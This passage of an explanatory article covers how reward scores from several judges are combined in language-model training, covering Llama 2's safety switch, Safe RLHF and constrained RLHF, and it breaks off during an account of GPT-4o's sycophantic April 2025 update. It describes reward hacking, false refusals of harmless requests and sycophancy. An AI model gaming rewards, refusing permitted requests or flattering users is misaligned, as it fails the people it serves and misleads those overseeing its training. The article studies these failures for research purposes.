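# Dual-approval reward schemes: training an AI system to satisfy several judges with different criteria

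## How several judges' scores become one training signal

A dual-approval reward scheme trains an AI system on scores from two or more judges that apply different criteria. One judge may score how useful an answer is and another how safe it is, or one may test whether a solution is correct while another measures its length. A judge is anything that gives scores during training: a person, a model that predicts people's verdicts, a written rule that a language model applies, or an automatic test. The training algorithm needs a single number for each output, so someone has to choose a formula for combining the scores. This choice matters mainly when the judges disagree, because the formula then determines what the system learns to do.

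Language model developers routinely combine rewards, with little theory to guide their choice of formula. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes that choice as an engineering decision, in which each project tunes its own formula and assumes that some setting will work.

### From a score to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible output, which for a language model means every answer it could write to a question. Training repeats three steps: the policy produces answers, a judge gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-reward answers become more probable. A program can supply the reward when it can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, but no program can check in the same way whether an explanation is clear. People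 can judge clarity, but training uses far more answers than they have time to read.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this with a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an answer. The standard example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on those rankings. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

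Rankings have an advantage over marks out of ten. People hand out marks inconsistently, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as the reason for showing them two outputs and asking which is better. The reward model still has to produce a number for each answer, and a formula ties the numbers to the choices. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

probability that a person prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

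A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five to every score would not change these probabilities. OpenAI had to set the zero point separately, at the average score of the contractors' own example answers. The zero point doesn't affect which answer wins when there is a single reward model, but it can when there are two, as the arithmetic further down shows.

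A reward model is also only trustworthy on answers that resemble the ones it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = r − β × log(probability under the policy now / probability under the starting model)

An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start of training has 2.3β subtracted from its reward. The logarithm of this probability ratio, averaged over answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and β sets how heavily drift is penalized. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the samples the reward model was trained on.

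The last piece is the algorithm that turns rewards into adjustments. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an extra model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that paper) and compares them with each other. Each answer gets an advantage:

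advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If one answer in a group of four is correct and scores 1, while the other three score 0, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Scores of 10 and 0 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the overall scale. The division also magnifies small differences in groups whose scores are close together. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, and one later variant omits the division.

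The idea of training a system to seek a person's approval owes much to Paul Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (AXRP podcast, 2021). His essay, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, imagines a human called Hugh and a machine called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasted this with a goal-directed machine, which pursues its own objective and may work against its users if they specified that objective slightly wrongly. The drawback is that Arthur's decisions are limited by the weaker of the two, since an action has to look good to both. A follow-up, Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, turned the thought experiment into a training procedure in which most actions go ahead without review, a human operator scores a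 small sample of them, and the learner trains to maximise that score. The reward model in RLHF plays a similar role to Arthur's estimate of Hugh's rating. Christiano also recognised that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he misunderstands them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find those actions.

### Why judges disagree

Two judges' scores for the same answer can differ for largely unrelated reasons, and a formula for combining them that suits one reason may be wrong for another.

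The judges may apply different criteria. An answer that gives exact doses for two medicines but no warning about combining them could deserve a high mark for usefulness and a low one for caution. Both marks would be correct, so more data or better judges would not remove the conflict. To combine the marks into one training signal, somebody has to decide how much caution a given amount of usefulness is worth.

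Judges may also share a criterion but make different errors. Developers sometimes train several reward models on the same comparisons, with small variations, to predict the same thing. If one model scores an answer 2 and another scores it −1, at least one is wrong, so the disagreement is a sign that the scores are unreliable. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers manage reinforcement learning runs, describes methods that moderate the reward for this reason wherever the models disagree.

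Finally, the judges may be groups of people with different values. Two groups comparing a pair of answers about abortion or immigration can understand the question in the same way, make no mistake, and still choose differently. Averaging their verdicts treats this difference in values as if it were measurement noise.

Labels seldom show why judges disagree. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The other 27.4% could include careless mistakes, different weightings of accuracy against tone, and real differences of opinion, and we can't tell them apart from the agreement rate alone. The cause still matters when choosing a formula to combine the scores. If the judges have different criteria, using the lowest score as the reward demands approval from all of them. If they are estimating the same quality, the same formula is a pessimistic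 way to handle measurement error. If the scores come from different groups of people, it gives the least satisfied group a veto.

### One reward model or several

Reward modelling can hide conflicts between judges. If a developer pools every comparison into one dataset and fits one reward model, each answer gets a single score and the conflicts don't appear in training. How they are resolved still depends on the instructions to the labellers, which labellers the developer hired, and how many prompts of each kind went into the dataset.

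The instructions given to labellers can determine which criteria a reward model favours, as InstructGPT shows. OpenAI recognised that its criteria would conflict, for example when a user asks for something harmful. It prioritised helpfulness in the training data, but for the final evaluation it asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the paper says its authors really cared about. The reward model therefore learned one ordering of the criteria, while the evaluation used another. The reward model's output would not have revealed this, because a score of 1.4 doesn't show how much of it came from helpfulness.

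With separate reward models for usefulness and caution, a developer can see that an answer is strong on one and weak on the other. The trade-off between them also becomes an explicit line in the training code, which Zhang and colleagues count as an advantage. However, the two scores must now be comparable, and nothing in the way reward models learn makes them so. The zero point of each is arbitrary. Their spreads can also differ, because the formula for preferences produces large gaps between scores where people agree strongly about which answer is better, and small gaps where they are split. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, points out that if a developer simply adds such scores, the one that varies most can dominate the total, whatever weights the developer intended.

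### Five rules, four answers

A combination rule is the formula that turns the scores into one reward. Five kinds cover most of what developers use.

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results.
- An AND rule pays the lowest of the scores, so an answer earns a high reward only if every judge scores it highly.
- A product rule multiplies the scores together, so that a zero from any judge cancels the rest.
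- A gate counts one judge's score only if another judge is satisfied. Brevity, for instance, might earn credit only in a correct answer.
- A constraint maximises one judge's average score while keeping another judge's average within a set limit.

Suppose a user asks about taking two medicines together, and the policy produces four answers. Two judges score each answer from 0 to 1, one for usefulness and the other for caution. Answer A explains everything but gives few warnings. Answer D does little more than refer the user to a pharmacist, and B and C fall in between. The gate in the last column sets the reward to the usefulness score if the caution score is at least 0.9, and to zero otherwise.

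| Answer | Usefulness | Caution | Equal-weight sum | AND (lowest score) | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | **1.30** | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.20 | **0.60** | 0.360 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.50 | **0.375** | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | **0.20** |

Each rule produces a different winner from the same judges' scores. The sum is highest for A because extra usefulness makes up for missing caution, point for point. The AND rule does not count surpluses, so B wins. The product falls between these two rules. It favors balanced scores, but C wins because its extra caution more than makes up for its lower usefulness. Requiring "caution at least 0.9, then most useful" leaves only D.

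If the four answers form one GRPO group, the sum gives A an advantage of +1.51 and B −0.90, so training pushes the policy towards A and away from B. The AND rule reverses this, giving A −0.63 and B +1.26. The sum also gives B and D the same total, and so the same advantage, although one is balanced and the other lopsided. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) raises this objection to weighted averages in general, and *GDPO* (2026) treats the problem as a loss of information in GRPO.

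Adjusting the weights does little to help the sum select moderate answers. Suppose usefulness has weight w and caution has weight 1 − w. A then has the highest sum when w is above about 0.474, D when w is below about 0.455, and C only between those values. B never has the highest sum. A developer who tuned the weights to get moderate answers would see the policy's target move from one extreme to the other over a change of about 0.02 in w. This result depends on the particular scores, but the pattern is common. A weighted sum can select only answers on the outer edge of what is achievable, and a balanced answer may lie inside that edge.

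Unlike the threshold in the table, a constraint applies to an average. A policy that must keep average caution at 0.9 or above does best by giving answer C 40% of the time and answer D 60% of the time. This brings average caution to exactly 0.9 and average usefulness to 0.32, compared with 0.2 for D alone. However, two answers in five then score below 0.9 for caution. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a single answer can do.

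The rules also fail in different ways when the judges' scales do not match. If the caution judge used a scale from 0 to 10, D would have the highest sum, 10.2 against 4.0 for A. The AND rule would pick A, because the usefulness score would always be the lower one and caution would have no influence. The product would still favour C, since rescaling multiplies every product by the same factor. Shifting the zero point by adding 1 to every usefulness score leaves A with the highest sum, but D then wins under both the AND rule and the product. Raw reward-model scores can also be negative, so two bad scores, such as −2 and −3, can give a high product, +6. The AND and product rules therefore need scores with a meaningful zero, which training on comparisons does not provide.

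One remedy is to transform each score before combining it. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) adds up transformed scores so that the total behaves like a logical AND. Each transformed score is the logarithm of a probability, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the method ranks answers much as a product rule does. Models trained on the transformed scores did similarly well on both rewards more often than models trained on the plain sum, which tended to score far higher on one.

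### When a higher reward is a worse result

Reward hacking means raising the reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) its average under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

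J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ improves the first reward and worsens the second. If the first is the proxy used in training and the second is what the designers want, training could lead from π to π′.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. The owner would prefer the two rooms, so the reward is hackable relative to the owner's preferences. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. So a reward can sometimes leave something out safely, but it is hard to tell when by looking at it.

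Skalse and colleagues show that if the policy may be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, two reward functions avoid being hackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them is constant. This is because a policy can mix behaviours in any proportion, and almost any two rewards will rank some pair of mixtures in opposite orders. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this makes the definition too restrictive to be useful, since practically every existing reward fails it. It argues that a definition should first ask whether the proxy was a reasonable stand-in for the true reward, and then set a threshold below which the true reward must fall to count as hacking. The objection seems right about how the term should be used. The result shows that hacking is possible for almost any pair of rewards, but it doesn't show how often it happens in training.

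With several judges, the definition applies twice. It applies first to the judges' criteria. Usefulness and caution are a hackable pair, because A beats D on one and loses on the other. Training on either alone can damage what the other measures, which is why there are two judges. The definition also applies to the combined reward, which is a proxy for whatever balance the designers had in mind. Li and colleagues call it multi-reward hacking when every policy that maximises the combined reward does worse, by the true standard, than some policy with a lower combined reward. They stress that this is a property of the combination, not of any single judge. In the medicine example, suppose the designers wanted an answer that was decent on both counts and would have chosen B. Training on the sum leads to A instead, so the result gets worse as the reward rises, even though both judges scored every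 answer correctly.

### How the policy can respond

Training on judges that disagree can produce several kinds of behaviour, sometimes within one system. The mildest is compromise, where the policy learns to give answers like B or C that partly meet each judge's criteria. This may be what the designers hoped for, as when an answer about medicines is informative and includes the one warning that matters. The compromise may also be a vague answer that no judge penalises much but that is little help to anyone.

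A policy may instead satisfy the easier judge and neglect the other if the combination rule rewards success on either criterion. A short answer is easier to write than a correct one, and declining to help is easier than helping safely. Zhang and colleagues describe an example from training a model to look up facts in a database. The developers added a reward for answers that mentioned items the search had returned. The model could then earn this reward by making one search, copying an item from the results into its answer, and stopping.

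When different judges score different prompts, the policy can learn to satisfy each judge separately instead of compromising between them. If a caution judge scores only medical questions and a usefulness judge scores everything else, the policy can give answers like D to questions that look medical and answers like A to the rest. That is good behaviour if the cue it uses to tell them apart tracks real risk. If the cue is just a phrase that happened to be common in the medical prompts, rewording a dangerous question is enough to get an answer like A.

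The policy may also find flawed outputs that satisfy every judge. In the medicine example, a fifth answer, E, could be fluent and detailed and end with a well-phrased warning, but get the interaction between the two drugs wrong. Neither judge has the pharmacology knowledge to notice the error, and both score E 0.95. E then has the highest sum, minimum and product, and it passes the gate.

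## Llama 2 and Safe RLHF: separate judges for helpfulness and safety

In 2022, developers of chat assistants found that usefulness and caution conflicted. Anthropic trained a single reward model on labels for both. In 2023, Meta trained two reward models and wrote a rule for switching between them. That year, a group at Peking University set a limit on average harm and maximised helpfulness within it, and researchers are still working on methods that set such limits. OpenAI has since used another rule for GPT-5, which multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores.

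### Anthropic's single preference model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected two separate sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a language model to help with tasks such as writing or editing, and picked the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

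Reward models trained mainly on one set were right much less than half the time on the other, which is worse than guessing. They tended to prefer the wrong answer. This makes sense, since a model that has learned to favour detailed, cooperative responses will also favour the detailed plan for the robbery.

Anthropic therefore trained one model, which it called a "preference model", on a mixture of the two sets. The model learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. One model can apply both criteria because the prompt often shows which one matters. Larger preference models did better on both sets at once and were less sensitive to the mixture's proportions.

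The assistant that Anthropic trained on these scores was very helpful, and much less harmful than one trained for helpfulness alone, but it was often evasive. This may be partly because of how Anthropic collected the harmlessness labels. Workers chose the more harmful response at each step, so their conversations got worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues thought this was a good way to explore bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. A model can learn from such data that a refusal is better than a robbery plan, but it learns less about the difference between a curt refusal and one that explains the problem and offers something else.

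Later that year, Anthropic tried to remove these evasive responses. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), it used human labels only for helpfulness and had an AI system judge harmlessness. A single model could still learn from both the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments.

### Llama 2-Chat: two reward models and a switch

Meta's Llama 2-Chat is a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that the two sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one reward model to score both well. A combined reward model would have to recognise adversarial prompts as well as pick the better response.

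Meta also collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Annotators wrote a prompt and compared two responses, following different guidelines for each criterion. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful under one set of guidelines and unsafe under the other. For the safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Meta excluded from the safety model's training data every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that people would prefer the safer response.

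Each reward model was more accurate than the other in its own area, but the helpfulness model's lead was much larger. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model picked the response that annotators preferred 63.2% of the time, and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety test set, the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Meta had trained each model on some of the other's data. These figures compare the two models only with each other, so they don't show how much better two models were than a single model trained on everything.

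During PPO training, Meta combined the scores, each between 0 and 1, as follows:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

Meta's rule is a kind of gate. An ordinary gate gives no reward when the safety judge rejects an answer, but Meta's rule gives the safety score as the reward, so making a very unsafe answer slightly safer can still raise its reward a little.

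Meta published scores for several answers to a request for "spicy" jokes to use at a comedy roast. The answers came from models that had trained on different amounts of safety data. Applying the switching rule to four of them gives these rewards:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if prompt tagged | Reward if untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude jokes about stupidity and weight | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
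| A joke about wrinkles, with a disclaimer | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | **0.66** |
| A refusal followed by two gentle jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| A refusal with general advice on humour | 0.94 | 0.41 | **0.94** | 0.41 |

On an untagged prompt, the first two answers are almost equally helpful and both get low safety scores, but their rewards are very different because only one is above the safety threshold. If helpfulness stays at 0.66, raising safety from 0.14 to 0.16 lifts the reward from 0.14 to 0.66, but raising safety further to 0.94 doesn't change it. When more caution makes an answer less helpful, a policy trained this way does best with an answer that is just above the threshold. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward, so the outright refusal scores highest.

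The switch can even penalise an improvement in safety. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.05. If its safety score rises from 0.14 to 0.16, its reward falls from 0.14 to 0.05, because the rule switches from the safety score to the helpfulness score. Under all five rules in the medicine example, by contrast, a higher score from one judge never lowers the reward.

The tags matter a lot because the threshold misses many unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe answers scored above it. If a prompt has no tag, the reward for these missed answers depends only on how helpful they are.

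Meta then rescaled the chosen score by applying the logit function, ln(p / (1 − p)), which maps scores between 0 and 1 back to an unbounded scale. It "whitened" the results, which in PPO usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Finally, it subtracted a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Meta found that the rescaling made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to this penalty. In the table, the untagged rewards of 0.05 and 0.66 become −2.94 and +0.66 after the logit step. The rescaling comes after the switch, so it doesn't remove the jump. It also gives a helpfulness score of 0.66 and a safety score of 0.66 the same value, although they come from different reward models.

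Meta measured whether safety training increased false refusals, in which a model turns down a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and varied the safety data from none to about 100,000 examples. More safety data led to more false refusals. On ordinary prompts they remained very rare, rising from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one case to eight. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta designed to look dangerous, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. One of these prompts asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, and the model refused on the grounds that crack is an illegal drug.

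The average helpfulness score hardly changed, so the average alone would not have revealed the problem. The experiment varied the amount of data and did not test the switch, so it doesn't show how many false refusals the switch caused. The switch also came late in development, because Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version of the model. This method generates several answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring one.

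Meta checked for reward hacking by scoring its models with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. If training had exploited flaws in Meta's own reward models, scores from those models could have risen without a matching rise in scores from the general one. Meta saw no such divergence and suggested that regularly updating its reward models might have helped.

### Safe RLHF: a limit on average harm

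*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats harm as something to keep within a limit. Labellers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separating the questions made labellers agree more often, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

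The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. A limit on cost needs a meaningful zero, which rankings alone don't provide, so Dai and colleagues used the safe and unsafe labels to set one. They imagined an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, gave it a cost of zero, and trained the model to place unsafe answers above it and safe answers below it. In effect,

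probability that an answer is unsafe = 1 / (1 + e^−cost)

A cost of +2 therefore corresponds to an 88% chance that the answer is unsafe, and a cost of −2 to 12%.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for every answer a policy could give, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a requirement on the average:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

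The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

#### From a limit to a moving weight

PPO maximises a single number and can't handle a separate limit. A standard technique, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. Let J_R be the policy's average reward, and let J_C be its average cost minus the limit, so that J_C is positive when the policy breaks the limit. The Lagrangian is

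L = J_R − λ × J_C, with λ ≥ 0

where λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. The policy tries to make L as large as possible, and an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can raise λ and push L down without end. If the policy is within the limit, J_C is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_R. The policy's best strategy against this opponent is to meet the limit and earn as much reward as it can, which is the original problem.

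Now hold λ fixed for a moment. J_R and J_C are averages over the same answers, so maximising L is the same as maximising the average of

reward − λ × cost

The limit drops out because the policy cannot change it. At any moment, then, Safe RLHF trains on a weighted sum. What sets it apart from an ordinary weighted sum is that λ keeps moving. After each update of the policy, Dai and colleagues change λ according to

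new λ = old λ × e^(α × old λ × J_C)

where α controls the speed. The exponent is positive when the policy breaks the limit, so λ rises. It is negative when the policy is safely within the limit, so λ falls. The following steps use the settings from their third round (α = 0.04, a starting λ of 1 and a limit of −3) with invented average costs:

| Step | Average cost | J_C | λ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
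| 1 | −1 | +2 | 1.083 |
| 2 | −2 | +1 | 1.131 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 1.131 |
| 4 | −4 | −1 | 1.081 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | 0.992 |

In the first two steps, the answers are too harmful on average, so λ, the weight on harm, rises for the next update. At step 3, the policy exactly meets the limit, so λ stays the same. After that, the policy is safer than required, so λ falls and training can focus on helpfulness again.

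*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the more common update, which moves λ in the direction of the violation and sets any negative result to zero. When λ is small, the Safe RLHF update raises it much more slowly. If λ has fallen to 0.1 and the policy exceeds the limit by 2, the common update with the same α would raise λ to 0.18, while the Safe RLHF update would raise it only to about 0.101. A policy that has been safe for a long time could therefore drift over the limit before the penalty recovers.

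In the medicine example, a policy that had to keep average caution at 0.9 did best by mixing answers C and D. The multiplier λ that produces this mixture is 1.2, because the two answers then earn the same total: 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.75 = 1.4 for C, and 0.2 + 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.4 for D. With a fixed weight of 1.2 and no limit on average caution, every mixture of C and D would earn that total. The limit determines the 40:60 ratio.

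#### What the experiment found

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions, and trained it in three rounds. Each round used new answers, new labels, and new reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set. They called the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

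Labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human evaluators also rated Beaver-v3 above Alpaca-7B by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points, respectively.

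These results came from the whole procedure, including the extra labels and attacks. To isolate the effect of the moving multiplier, Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 and above did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did in GPT-4's evaluations.

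This is good evidence that adjusting the multiplier during training is useful, but it doesn't show that fixed weights can't match it. Once λ settles, Safe RLHF is training on a fixed weighted sum, so a developer who already knew the right weight could aim for the same policy. The advantage of Safe RLHF is that it finds the weight during training and can change it as the policy changes. The developer still has to choose a limit on harm, but that limit is easier to interpret than a weight.

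A policy that is still learning to satisfy both judges can give inconsistent answers. When a researcher asked Beaver-v1 about the ideal murder weapon, it declined to answer, discussed knives and guns, and then declined again. Dai and colleagues regard such answers as an intermediate stage in improving helpfulness and harmlessness together. Beaver-v3 refused the same question without suggesting a weapon.

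#### Why a safe average can hide harmful answers

A limit on average cost allows safe answers to offset harmful ones. Suppose 80% of a policy's answers have a cost of −5 and the other 20% have a cost of +5. The average is −3, so the policy meets the limit used in the later rounds, even though the cost model rates one answer in five as almost certainly harmful.

The policy can also offset harmful answers by making its refusals of obviously dangerous requests even safer. Lowering the cost of these refusals from −4 to −8 lowers the average, which allows more harm elsewhere. This would be reward hacking, because nobody benefits when an already safe refusal becomes safer. Beaver-v3's low rate of harmful answers suggests that it did not do this on a large scale, but the constraint doesn't prevent it.

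Meta's switch applies to individual answers, so a safe answer to one prompt can't make up for an unsafe answer to another. But it sets no target for the overall rate of harmful answers, which a limit on the average at least influences. Dai and colleagues lowered their limit to −3 because a stricter limit leaves less room for harmful answers.

### When each reward has its own limit

Safe RLHF limits harm but puts no limit on the helpfulness reward, which is a problem if the reward model becomes unreliable at high scores. Bai and colleagues tested for this in 2022 by splitting their comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored its answers with both. The scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting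 errors specific to that model.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem with several rewards at once in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They call the level of a reward beyond which further increases make the output worse the "proxy point". In their experiment, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely its line matched the wording of the real one. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. Human ratings would have been expensive, so the researchers used the average of several other automatic measures of text quality and variety as the true standard.

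Moskovitz and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases, quality by the true standard rose at first and then fell as the reward kept increasing. They then fitted a surface to the results to predict which combination of the two rewards would give the best text. The best combination did not match the two proxy points, the reward levels at which quality had peaked in the separate runs. They attribute the mismatch to correlation between the rewards.

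Correlation could have this effect because matching the wording of a line often means matching its intent too. Training on one reward then also raises the other, so a level that was harmless when a reward was trained alone may be too high when both are used. A developer therefore can't find the point where each judge stops being reliable by itself and assume it will be the same when the judges are combined. The evidence for the size of the effect is thin. No single run had reached the best combination, which was predicted from the fitted surface, and the experiment covered one small model and one pair of rewards.

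Their remedy is to give each reward its own target, called a proxy point. One version keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to equal its target. Each reward has a multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, but here the multiplier can become negative, so if the wording score rises above its target, training starts to push it back down. A milder version sets the multiplier to zero once a reward reaches its target. This is simpler, but the score can keep rising as a side effect of training on the other reward.

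Moskovitz and colleagues report that these constraints improved the text as measured by their true standard. Finding the targets is difficult because it requires a more trustworthy judge than the rewards themselves. They either ran training several times and fitted a surface to the results, or consulted this judge periodically during a single run and adjusted the targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a single learned reward model, and used a second, "gold" model as the true standard to locate the proxy point.

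### Making the limit hold on new prompts

Dai and colleagues updated λ from a moving average of recent costs on training prompts, so a policy can meet the cost limit in training but exceed it when users ask other questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. Its method requires high confidence that the limit holds, instead of only an acceptable average cost as in Safe RLHF.

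Suppose, for example, that the limit is −3, and a policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts have an average cost of −3.2 with a standard deviation of 4. The sample average is within the limit, but the true average could be higher. A standard calculation puts its 95% upper bound at about −2.99, just over the limit, so a developer who wanted 95% confidence would have to reject this policy or test it further. With 2,000 prompts and the same average and standard deviation, the upper bound would be about −3.05, and the policy would pass. This kind of guarantee covers new prompts of the same kind as those in the test, but not prompts that users find by searching for ways to make the model fail.

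Even with high confidence in an average, safe answers can still offset harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which can make it harder for many safe answers to mask a few very harmful ones. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer.

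*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the Lagrangian method, with its moving multiplier, does not guarantee both safety and the best achievable reward, and that the multiplier would need tuning for individual prompts. It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when average cost exceeds the limit, and proves a bound on how far the best policy under this penalty can exceed the limit. Safe answers can still offset harmful ones, because the penalty depends on the average.

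Other researchers have studied the training process, in which the policy and its multiplier can oscillate, with the policy growing more cautious as λ rises and less cautious as it falls. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the standard guarantee requires simplifying assumptions and applies to the average over all training steps. Developers normally release the final policy, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* addresses that case. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier Safe RLHF methods had only experimental support, and proves that two new algorithms converge without a separate reward model. Convergence proofs depend on their assumptions, however, and a constrained rule failed in a 2026 test on producing correct, short answers.

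A policy may also break the limit before it learns to meet it, as in the first two steps of the multiplier example. If people give the feedback during training, they will see the harmful answers it produces. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy used in training to meet the constraints, including temporary variants created only to collect feedback.

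All of these limits apply to a measured cost, which can be wrong. In the last round of Safe RLHF, the cost model misjudged whether an answer was safe for about one in seven answers in its test data. If a policy learns to produce harmful answers that the cost model scores at −4, those answers help it meet the limit. A larger sample of new prompts would make the cost estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

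## GPT-4o in April 2025: adding users' approval to the existing rewards

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the ChatGPT model GPT-4o days after releasing it. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The reward models for Llama 2-Chat and Safe RLHF had learned from labellers who followed guidelines, but for this update OpenAI added a reward based on feedback from ChatGPT's users, who can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down for any reason. OpenAI later concluded that the new reward had helped to upset the balance among the other rewards.

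### What OpenAI changed

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates each response using several reward signals. These measure, among other things, whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

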